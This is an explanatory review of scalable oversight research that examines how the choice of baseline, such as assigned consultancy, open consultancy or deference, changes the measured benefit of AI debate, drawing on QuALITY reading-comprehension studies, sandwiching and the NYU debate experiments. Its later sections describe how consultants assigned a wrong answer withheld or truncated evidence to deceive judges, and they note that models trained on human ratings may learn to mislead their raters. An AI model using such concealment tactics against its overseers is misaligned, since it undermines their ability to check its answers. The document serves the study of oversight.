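# Choice of baseline in comparisons of AI oversight protocols

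## What a comparison of oversight protocols measures

An oversight protocol is a procedure that a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, uses to evaluate a stronger AI's answers. Researchers test a protocol by counting how often the judge reaches the correct answer, and they usually report the improvement over a simpler arrangement, called the baseline. The most studied protocol is debate, in which two AIs argue to the judge for opposing answers. The choice of baseline affects how large debate's improvement looks, and sometimes whether there is an improvement at all.

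Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Developers tune language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, partly on human ratings, so the models learn to produce whatever raters approve of. When raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, training rewards answers that merely sound right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names mathematical proofs, software engineering and medical diagnosis as work where people can no longer simply check the output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a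 right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to extend what a weak judge can supervise. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each AI does best by exposing the other's errors.

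Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have ranked every destination and might have forgotten about the passport, but can follow this one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

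### Questions with known answers

An experimenter must know the right answer to score a judge, but the situation of real interest is one where nobody can check the answer. Bowman and colleagues therefore choose tasks that human specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current models cannot. The specialists supply the correct answers, and the non-specialists stand in for supervisors whose task is beyond their ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replace the specialists with the answer keys of existing datasets, and most later studies do the same. Elasky and colleagues use programming problems and logic puzzles, where a program can check each answer.

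The experimenter also needs a gap between judge and expert, and one way to create it is to withhold information. In a hidden-source task, the experts can read a text that the judge cannot, and the judge learns about it only through what the experts write and quote. In a visible task, everyone sees the same material, so any gap has to come from a difference in ability.

Much of the hidden-source work uses questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers, most of whom had a background in literature or teaching, had to read each passage in full. For each question, five annotators then each had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer. Questions that most of them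 got wrong went into HARD, a subset of 3,360. Other readers, with no time limit, confirmed that each question had one clear answer. On a sample of questions, the majority vote of three new readers, also without a time limit, matched the answer key 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on HARD questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) adapted the dataset for debate. It took HARD questions about science-fiction stories and kept two options for each, the correct one and the wrong one that the unhurried readers had most often marked as the best distractor, so a guess is right half the time. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge hardly helps. In 91% of the debates, judges put the probability of either answer between 45% and 55% before hearing any argument. Experts can back their claims with short quotations, which the software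 marks as genuine.

It is unclear how far such results carry over to a supervisor who can see everything but still not understand it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, concede that the experts' only advantage in their hidden-source experiment is access to the text. A debater there can solve the judge's problem by quoting the decisive sentence, but in mathematics there may be no such sentence to quote.

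### The baselines

The table lists the arrangements that researchers have compared with debate. A consultant is a single expert who argues to the judge without an opponent.

| Baseline | How it works | What a researcher learns by subtracting its score from debate's |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | The judge answers directly with no expert's help and, where there is a source text, without seeing it | Whether debate helps at all |
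| Judge with the source | The judge answers directly after reading the full text otherwise reserved for the experts | How much accuracy the judge loses because the text is hidden |
| Assigned consultancy | One expert argues for an answer given to it, which is the wrong one half the time | What an opponent adds when the adviser may be lying |
| Open consultancy | One expert chooses an answer and then argues for it | What an opponent adds when the adviser argues for its own choice |
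| Double consultancy | The judge reads separate arguments for both answers, written by consultants who never see each other's text | What the exchange adds once the judge has heard both sides |
| Deference | The stronger model's own answer is final, with no judging | Whether judging beats trusting the model |

The unassisted judge is an easy baseline to beat in a hidden-source task, where almost any honest quotation helps. It is much harder to beat in a visible task, because the judge can work on the problem directly. The judge with the source can serve as a baseline only in tasks where there is a source to provide.

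Michael and colleagues introduced assigned consultancy as a deliberate worst case of training on human approval, and it became the usual baseline for debate. Kenton and colleagues also used it, but warned that it is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy for the same reason. Open consultancy is also closer to ordinary use, since a user typically reviews one model's answer (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*). Researchers disagree about whether open consultancy is the fairer test of debate when the adviser may be scheming. Its counterpart is open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it.

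Measuring the accuracy of deference only requires testing the model by itself, yet a protocol can easily do worse than deference. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that researchers should check whether protocols beat it. In a preliminary experiment, they gave 192 people difficult two-option questions and let them chat with GPT-3.5 (the March 2023 version) before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People assisted by it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read its arguments for both options. Only the 69% figure differed significantly from the model's own accuracy.

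### Gain, and the share of the gap

The simplest way to report a comparison is a difference:

gain = protocol score − baseline score

In the first debate experiment, two AIs competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a picture. Irving and colleagues report that debate raised the classifier's accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%, a gain of 29.5 points.

Gains are hard to compare across tasks. Ten points mean one thing if the judge could at best have improved by twelve, and another if there was room for fifty. Where a source text exists, the judge who reads it supplies a rough ceiling and the unassisted judge a floor:

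share of the gap recovered = (protocol − unassisted judge) / (judge with the source − unassisted judge)

Suppose the unassisted judge scores 50%, the judge with the source 90%, and debate 70%. Debate gains 20 of the 40 points between the two judges, a share of one half. A share of 0 means the protocol added nothing, and a share of 1 means the judge did as well as the judge with the source. The ratio follows one that Burns and colleagues devised in 2023 for a related problem, training a strong model on a weak model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates their ratio. The ceiling in their ratio is a strong model trained on true labels, so it measures something different.

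The ratio is unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports results from a 500-question mathematics test on which the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%. Each question is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a single changed answer from the model under test moves the ratio by more than two percentage points. The ratio has no sensible meaning when the floor is above the ceiling, as in one comparison in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), where the weak model scored 0.894 and the supposed ceiling was 0.891.

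The plain gain can vary widely with the choice of baseline. In a recent experiment, Jiang and colleagues took 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right, and had weaker models (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B) judge between them. Debate scored 49.2%, averaged over all conditions. The table subtracts three different baselines from that score.

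| Baseline | Baseline score | Debate's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | 19.6% | +29.6 points |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% | −7.8 points |
| Deference to the better of the two models | 64.6% | −15.4 points |

The large positive figure may overstate the value of debate. An unassisted judge had to choose among all the options, whereas a judge who heard the debate chose between two proposals, one of which was certain to be correct. Choosing between the two at random would have scored 50%, so the whole gain over the unassisted judge could have come from the shorter list, with the arguments contributing nothing on average. The deference figure is also limited, because deferring to the better model requires knowing which one it is. Still, even the cooperative protocol that Jiang and colleagues propose in place of debate scores lower than deference, at 62.1%.

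### How the consultant's accuracy enters the score

The two forms of single consultancy can give very different numbers for the same judge. To see why, let h be the probability that the judge is right when the consultant argues for the correct answer, and d the probability that the judge is right when the consultant argues for the wrong one. A high d means the judge is hard to mislead.

In assigned consultancy each case makes up half the test, so the score is the plain average that Khan and colleagues use:

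assigned consultancy = (h + d)/2

If the consultant picks its own answer and is right with probability p, the correct case comes up with probability p and the wrong case with probability 1 − p:

open consultancy = ph + (1 − p)d

A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right exactly when the consultant is right, so h = 1 and d = 0. The assigned score is then 50%, whatever the consultant knows, and the open score is p, the same as the score of deference. Khan and colleagues used the 50% case in their plot of judge accuracy against how often consultants won the judge over, adding a point at 50% accuracy for a consultant who always wins.

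With invented numbers, let the consultant be right 90% of the time and compare that judge with a more sceptical one.

| Judge | h | d | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 1.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Sceptical | 0.8 | 0.6 | 70% | 78% | 90% |

The ranking of the judges reverses in open consultancy. Over 100 questions, the sceptic catches 6 of the consultant's 10 errors but rejects 18 of its 90 correct answers, and so scores 78%, while a judge who always defers scores 90%. A debate that scored 80% would be 10 points better than the sceptic in assigned consultancy, 2 points better than the sceptic in open consultancy, and 10 points worse than deference in open consultancy.

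The open formula minus the assigned one is (p − ½)(h − d), so open consultancy is the harder baseline whenever the consultant is right more often than not and the judge does better with a truthful consultant than with a lying one. To beat deference, the judge must reject more wrong answers than correct ones, that is, (1 − p)d > p(1 − h). The sceptic's judging improves on the model's own answers when the consultant is right less than 75% of the time, and makes them worse when the consultant is right more often than that. A judge whose skill stays fixed will therefore find deference harder to beat as models improve, even though deference catches none of the remaining errors.

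The assigned formula also explains how readers can misread a low consultancy score. Quanta Magazine, reporting on the experiment by Khan and colleagues, contrasted 76% accuracy in debate with 54% in "debate-free tests" and said the lower figure was barely better than a coin flip. The 54% came from assigned consultancy, in which half of the consultants were told to argue for the wrong answer. A judge who trusted every consultant would have scored 50%, however well the consultants had read the story.

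The formula uses the same d for both forms of consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues found that judges do worse against a wrong consultant that chose its answer than against one that was assigned it. They suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average for the judge as well. An open-consultancy baseline estimated by putting assigned-consultancy values of h and d into the formula will therefore probably be somewhat too high.

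## Unaided readers and the model alone: the studies of 2022

Before consultancy became the usual baseline, researchers compared people who had help with people who had none, as in three experiments published in 2022. In two, readers answered questions about a story with or without written arguments for two opposing answers, and the arguments made no clear difference. In the third, people answered questions with the help of a chatbot and did much better than they had alone. The researchers also scored the chatbot by itself, and people using it beat that score by a much smaller margin.

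### One argument for each answer

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people rather than models wrote the arguments. The researchers took stories from a draft of QuALITY and hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. A writer read the whole story, then argued for one of two answers to each question in at most 500 characters, backed by one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended: 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

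The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had access to the full story for only 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to choose an answer. In one condition, they saw only the story. In a second, they also saw the writers' quotations for both answers and could click on a quotation to jump to its place in the text. A third condition added the arguments. Workers rotated through the conditions but never saw the same question twice.

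Each question paired the correct answer with a wrong one that most of the hurried readers had chosen when QuALITY's makers tested the question, that most of the unhurried readers had named as the best distractor, or both. Parrish and colleagues give exact accuracies for these groups of questions separately. The last two columns are simple subtractions.

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments | Gain over story only | Gain over story and quotations |
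|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% | +3.7 | −1.6 |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% | +5.2 | −4.6 |

The sign of the gain depends on the baseline in every row. If the researchers had compared the full package only with the story by itself, they could have reported that debate-style arguments helped by one to five points. The middle condition shows that the quotations can account for all of that improvement. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the quotations helped and that the arguments had no clear effect, but they do not claim that the arguments did harm.

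Lack of time is an unlikely explanation. The median judge who had arguments to read finished in 57 seconds, and in a pilot the researchers found almost no difference between limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Distrust doesn't explain much either. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 had chosen to ignore the arguments, some of them after being misled, but they were about as accurate as the rest. In the condition with arguments, each extra quotation supporting an answer did raise the rate at which judges chose it, by 4.2 percentage points.

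Parrish and colleagues suspected another cause for the null result. The two arguments for each question were independent, so neither writer pointed out the flaws in the other's case. This arrangement is closer to double consultancy than to debate, so the result is weak evidence of what an exchange between the two sides would add.

### A round of counter-arguments

The group tested this in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). A new set of freelance writers saw the existing arguments for both answers and wrote a counter-argument to one of them, in which they could include further quotations. The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best with access to the story. These judges had five minutes for each judgment, with the story open. They answered after the opening arguments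 and again after the counter-arguments.

For comparison, the same judges answered other questions with the story and the quotations but no arguments. The researchers had already shown that quotations help, so they left out the story-only condition and tested the arguments against the stronger of the two earlier baselines.

Judges could also abstain. Under the first payment rule, they could expect to earn more by abstaining if they were less than 60% sure, and a later rule raised that threshold to 75%. The table gives the results after the counter-arguments, and its last column is calculated from the others.

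| Abstaining pays below | What judges saw with the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| 60% sure | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| 75% sure | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

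The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy under either rule. Adding counter-arguments did not help. Under the first rule, judges who were given arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the counter-arguments and 72.2% after.

Poor writing does not obviously explain the result. The researchers rated the arguments for four of the stories, and the averages were all above 7 out of 10. They also judged that at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they were attacking. These were the researchers' own ratings, though, and a single written reply makes for a very short debate. More turns may not matter much, since judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

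### Why readers with the story were hard to help

The baseline in these two experiments falls between the unassisted judge and the judge with the source. Judges could search the text but did not have time to read it properly. With only the story and 90 seconds, they were right 62% to 70% of the time, and quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%. By comparison, a judge with no help starts near 50% in a two-option task where the source is hidden.

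That leaves much less room for a protocol to show a gain. If the 93.5% that Pang and colleagues measured for unhurried readers is a fair ceiling, a perfect protocol could have added about 20 points to the score of judges with quotations, against more than 40 for judges who start from a guess. (The ceiling is approximate, because it comes from the four-option version of the questions.)

The quotations also gave judges part of what a debate is supposed to provide. People who had read the whole story selected them while looking for the best evidence on each side, and judges could click through to read the surrounding lines. The arguments could still help by explaining how that evidence bore on the question, but judges who could check the context apparently either did not need the explanation or were misled by it about as often as they were helped.

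So the null results apply to judges who could look things up in the story. Neither main experiment tested judges who couldn't see it, which is the situation debate is meant for. Michael and colleagues later hid the story from the judge and found that debate between people did help. But they also changed the baseline to assigned consultancy and let judges question the debaters and decide when to stop. Because they made these changes together, it isn't possible to say how much of the new result came from hiding the story.

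### Sandwiching

The chatbot experiment grew out of a proposal in Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She suggested picking a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, and then finding ways for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. She called this sandwiching because the model sits between the two groups. One of her examples is medical advice. GPT-3, a language model of the time, had been trained on a great deal of medical text, both sound and unsound, and the challenge was for people with no medical training to get reliable advice from it without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

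Bowman and colleagues describe such work as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model or how they use it until they are confident in the results. The experts grade the results only after that. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that produces correct results on the first pass through the inner loop, so that the experts' grades are no longer needed.

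Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions in two tasks. One used MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY with a five-minute limit, so participants could only skim the story, while the model had all of it in its context. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

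The researchers hired five people for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, and saw the correct answer after every question. Participants could ask the assistant anything and wipe its memory of the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer.

### The person, the model, and the two together

The experiment produced scores for the person alone, the model alone, and the person talking to the model. The researchers scored the model in more than one way. In the simplest, they gave it the question and took the answer it rated most likely. In the most elaborate, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered based on the version that a separate model scored highest.

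| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| *Gain over the person alone* | +18.2 | +28.2 |
| *Gain over the model asked directly* | +18.2 | +17.6 |
| *Gain over the model's best of 20* | +9.8 | +9.9 |

On QuALITY, people assisted by the model scored 28.2 points higher than people alone and 9.9 points higher than the model at its best. The first figure measures how much the assistant helped, but the second matters more for oversight because it measures the gain over deferring to the model. On this evidence, the participants added something on both tasks in 2022.

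The model-alone baseline depends on how the model is prompted. More elaborate prompting raised it by about eight points on each task, so a researcher who prompts the model more carefully will report a smaller gain for the people supervising it. On MMLU, the elaborate prompt also included five sample questions with their correct answers, which is a small amount of expert help. The participants also received some expert help, since they saw the correct answer after every question.

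Bowman and colleagues also mention a gain of up to 36 points over unaided performance. That figure compares the accuracy of confidence-weighted votes among four participants on QuALITY, which was 86.0% with the model and 50.0% without it. Voting raised unaided readers' accuracy only slightly, from an individual average of 48.6%, but it added 9.2 points when readers had the assistant. The 36 points therefore include the benefit of pooling four people's answers as well as that of the assistant.

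The person-alone baseline also depended on who counted as a non-expert. The researchers left out one participant from each group of five who had done far better than the others without help, scoring 84% on MMLU in one group and 89% on QuALITY in the other. They had a reason to, since sandwiching needs people who know less than the model and both participants had beaten its best score. But including them would have raised the person-alone averages to about 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY. The effect on the gains is unknown without the two participants' scores with the assistant.

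A chatbot helped hurried readers of QuALITY much more than Parrish and colleagues' written arguments had, partly because the readers with the chatbot had more options to choose from. If a reader either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of 48.6% on four options means knowing about 31% of the answers. The same calculation gives between 25% and 40% for the story-only readers in the single-turn experiment. The two groups knew a similar share of the answers, but those with four options had more room to raise their scores.

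The assistant could also answer the reader's own questions. One participant's most reliable method was to ask for a quotation that contained the answer, which the participant could then check against the story. Quotations had helped in the single-turn experiment as well. Bowman and colleagues did not test quotations without conversation, so the gain they measured could have come largely from pointing readers to the right page.

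Participants also had an advantage that a real overseer might lack, because the QuALITY instructions warned them that simply asking the assistant for the answer would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right. Even so, when the pooled vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct only 88% of the time on QuALITY and 81% on MMLU.

These scores are for a 2022 assistant, which did no better than the participants on MMLU when asked directly. It made plenty of mistakes, but nobody had told it to defend a wrong answer. The experiment did not test how people would cope with an adviser trying to mislead them.

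## The New York University debates and the first consultancy baseline

In November 2023, Michael and colleagues at New York University published a test of how well people judge an expert who may be misleading them, and whether hearing from an opponent helps. Judges answered questions about a story they could not read, after either hearing a debate or questioning a single consultant who defended the wrong answer half the time. With human debaters and consultants, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. With GPT-4 in those roles, the scores were 78% and 80%, so debate had no advantage. Part of the change came from the consultancy baseline, which rose because GPT-4 was a poor liar and judges usually caught it.

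### How a session worked

Nineteen people took part, each as both expert and judge. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, said that the students came in for several hours a week over several months. Leaderboards ranked participants by their average scores, but judges earned the same hourly pay whatever they scored.

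The researchers chose questions that all of QuALITY's untimed readers had answered correctly and that those readers thought needed more than a sentence or two of context. This made it less likely that a debater could settle a question with one quotation.

At the start of a debate, the judge read the question and gave a probability for each answer. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Between rounds, the judge could comment, ask questions and change the probabilities, which the debaters could see. A statement could be up to 750 characters, with at most 250 characters of quotation, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The software held back each statement until both debaters had finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write.

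The judge decided when to stop and received this score:

judge's score = log₂(q) − 0.05t

Here q is the final probability the judge assigned to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Before any penalty for continuing, a judge who finishes 95% sure scores −0.07 if right and −4.32 if wrong, so being confident in the wrong answer lowers the score sharply. The penalty for continuing discouraged judges from prolonging a session until the experts had quoted most of the story. It was mild enough that a judge who was 90% sure would still gain on average from another round that raised this to 92%.

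Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. The score included no penalty for length, because a penalty might have led debaters who expected to lose to try to lose quickly.

Consultancy followed the same rules as debate, but with one expert. The consultant could write 1,500 characters per round, including 500 of quotation, which matched the total for two debaters. The judge saw both answers and knew which one the consultant was defending, but not whether it was correct. The judge could also keep asking questions for as long as another round seemed worth the penalty. That makes this version of consultancy a stronger baseline than a single written argument.

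### Why half the consultants defended the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues said they assigned the wrong answer half the time partly to model a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings. A model trained this way may learn to mislead its raters without being told to, and the dishonesty may be hard to detect. Consultancy makes the dishonesty explicit by ordering the expert to defend a false answer. Julian Michael later said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that his group's study was the first to use consultancy to measure progress on debate.

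The other reason was to make the scores comparable. In the debates, one side always had the correct answer, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time. If the consultant had usually been right, a judge could have done better than that by always agreeing, whatever the quality of the discussion. Assigning the consultant each answer with equal probability kept this baseline at 50% for both protocols.

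The rule of equal starting odds makes sense for measuring how much information a judge gets from a discussion, whether or not models lie. If the aim is to predict how debate would compare with ordinary training, the rule is deliberately pessimistic, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time. Bowman gave another reason for assigning sides when he presented the work. He did not want to assume that a model asked to pick a side would pick the one its evidence best supported.

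### Results with human experts

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the protocols were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. The percentages imply about 24 wrong judgments in debate and 25 in consultancy. With those counts, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from zero to 21 points, and one more correct judgment in consultancy would have raised p to about 0.07.

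The study had no separate condition in which judges answered without help, but judges nearly always started close to 50%, so that figure can serve as the floor. For the ceiling, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters afterwards whether the official answer was correct, and estimated from their ratings that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. Debate therefore recovered about 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and consultancy about 56%. Both protocols helped a great deal, which the difference between them does not show.

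Human debate was the only setting in which judges' scores averaged better than −1, which they would have received by stopping immediately at 50%. The penalty explains at most 0.2 of consultancy's average of −1.24, and the rest came from uncertain judgments and from judges who were confidently wrong. Even in human debate, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

Michael and colleagues also report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds (2.7 to 4.0). But experts wrote more per round in debate (1,319 characters between the two debaters, against 1,004 for the consultant), so debates probably had only about 10% less text to read. The difference in evidence was larger, with debaters revealing 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%. The researchers suspect that consultants have to quote more because nobody challenges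 false claims, whereas in debate a claim gains some credibility when the opponent can't refute it.

The comparison was not fully controlled. The group collected debates from February to August 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and added GPT-4 in July. Participants came and went over those months, so the two protocols had different mixes of people. Judges had more general experience by the time consultancy began, but they were used to debates and still learning to question consultants, so it is unclear which protocol the timing favoured. After a statistical adjustment for differences between judges, the gap was still significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487). The adjustment did not cover differences between the people arguing, so a few unusually good or bad liars among the consultants could have shifted the baseline.

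### What an opponent brought out

Michael and colleagues printed the transcripts for one question in all four settings. They picked it because debate had succeeded and consultancy had failed, so it illustrates how an opponent can help but is not evidence of how often one does. The story is about a Russian spy named Pashkov, and the question was why he sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong answer was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

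In the human debate, the honest debater opened with a passage in which the arrested Cubans claim they were "framed by a fat little Russian". The other debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured any disturbance near the United States. At first the judge leaned towards the wrong answer. The honest debater then showed that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

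The human consultant defended the wrong answer and used the same remark about disturbances. The judge was suspicious and asked what evidence someone might cite for the other side. The consultant mentioned the arrest and quoted the passage about the discovery of the weapons, but ended the quote before the Cubans' claim that they had been framed. The judge then asked for the beginning and end of the story, neither of which helped. After eleven statements from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, but noted that the consultant might be hiding something.

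The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong judgment and labelled the causes, often giving one session several labels. In 52% of the consultancy errors, or about 13 sessions, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, an honest opponent has a reason to supply that evidence without being asked.

Judges who persisted could sometimes get evidence that the consultant had left out. In another consultancy, about convicts whose bodies are altered for work on other planets, the judge noticed gaps between the quoted passages and asked for the missing text by position number. One gap contained a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by taking the work, which supported the answer the consultant was arguing against. The judge got the question right after many rounds, but Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical. In feedback sessions,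 participants shared tactics for both roles. Judges learned to request specific lines, and dishonest consultants learned to say that the text contained nothing to support the other side, or to seem helpful when a judge grew suspicious.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. Michael and colleagues argue that better debaters and more patient judges would fix many of these mistakes, whereas more skilled consultants would hide evidence even better. They therefore expect debate's advantage over consultancy to grow as experts improve.

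The argument is plausible, but the error counts only partly support it. More skilled experts would also make better dishonest debaters, as the researchers point out, and the counts can't show whether the honest side would gain more from the extra skill. The researchers also labelled the errors themselves, and each protocol had only about 25.

### How a consultant's skill at lying moves the baseline

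The researchers also used GPT-4 as a less skilled expert. They gave it the full story, the rules and two example sessions, but did not train it to argue or deceive. It quoted less than half as much per round as the human experts and often repeated itself. About a quarter of what it quoted as a consultant, and a third of what it quoted as a debater, had already appeared in the session.

GPT-4's consultancy score was nevertheless higher than the human one because dishonest GPT-4 consultants deceived judges less often. Judges were right 87% of the time against dishonest GPT-4 consultants, compared with 60% against dishonest human consultants. With honest GPT-4 consultants, they were right only 74% of the time.

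Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, less often than a judge who guessed would have been wrong, even though the consultants controlled all the evidence. The judge knew which answer the consultant was supposed to defend, so a consultant who refused to answer questions would have looked dishonest, and deceiving the judge required a believable case. GPT-4 was bad at making one. Judges found that it sometimes gave away the correct answer when they asked it to summarize the whole story or asked about the other option, and its quotations could be unrelated to its claims. Catching it in a clumsy lie gave judges a strong reason to choose the other answer. An honest GPT-4 consultant gave them no such clear signal, so they might go on doubting it even when it was right.

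Assigned consultancy averages the judge's accuracy with honest consultants (h) and with dishonest ones (d), so if better lying lowers d by ten points, the baseline falls by five. The table shows this effect. The human value of h assumes that exactly half the consultants were honest (2 × 74% − 60% = 88%). The last row is hypothetical and combines GPT-4's honest consultancies and debates with the human consultants' skill at lying.

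| Experts | h | d | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 60% | 74% | 84% | +10 points |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% | 78% | −2 points |
| GPT-4, lying as well as people | 74% | 60% | 67% | 78% | +11 points |

Debate's gain over consultancy was 12 points lower when GPT-4 replaced people as debater and consultant. Half of the drop came from worse debates and half from a higher consultancy baseline. If GPT-4 had lied as well as the human consultants and nothing else had changed, debate would have appeared to help by 11 points, even though judges would have learned no more from its debates. A better liar would also be a more dangerous debater, so the debate score would probably change too. Still, an experimenter can make the gain large by using consultants that lie well, or small or even negative by using ones that lie badly.

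Michael and colleagues see the lower human baseline as part of the case for debate. They expect models to become more persuasive, and think GPT-4 may lie poorly partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest. If so, the human sessions are a better guide to future models than the GPT-4 sessions. The evidence for a general trend was weak at the time, because it came from only two kinds of expert and neither GPT-4 score differed significantly from either human score. The evidence for a difference between dishonest people and dishonest GPT-4 is stronger, since a gap of 27 points is hard to attribute to chance even with only about 40 or 50 sessions on each side.

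### If the consultant were usually right

The same figures give a rough idea of how much the human result depends on the 50/50 rule. The following arithmetic is not from Michael and colleagues. Suppose that human consultants defended the correct answer with probability p instead of half the time, and that judges kept the same accuracy with each kind of consultant, h = 88% and d = 60%. Consultancy would match debate's 84% when

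0.88p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.84

p = 0.24 / 0.28 ≈ 0.86

The formula gives consultancy a score of 79.6% if the consultant is right 70% of the time, which is still lower than debate's score. Consultancy would score higher than debate only if the consultant were right more than about 86% of the time. At that threshold, simply accepting the consultant's answer would score 86%, two points more than either debate or consultancy.

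The break-even point is imprecise because there were only about 48 consultancies with honest people. Two more mistakes in them would have lowered h to about 84%, and even a consultant who was always right would then barely have matched debate.

More seriously, h and d would not stay fixed. A judge who knew that the consultant was right 86% of the time would begin with odds of about six to one in the consultant's favour. If the discussion alone would have left the judge 30% sure of the consultant's answer, combining it with those starting odds would leave the judge 72% sure. Judges would therefore accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, which would raise h and lower d. In these experiments they would soon have learned to do this, because they saw the correct answer after every session.

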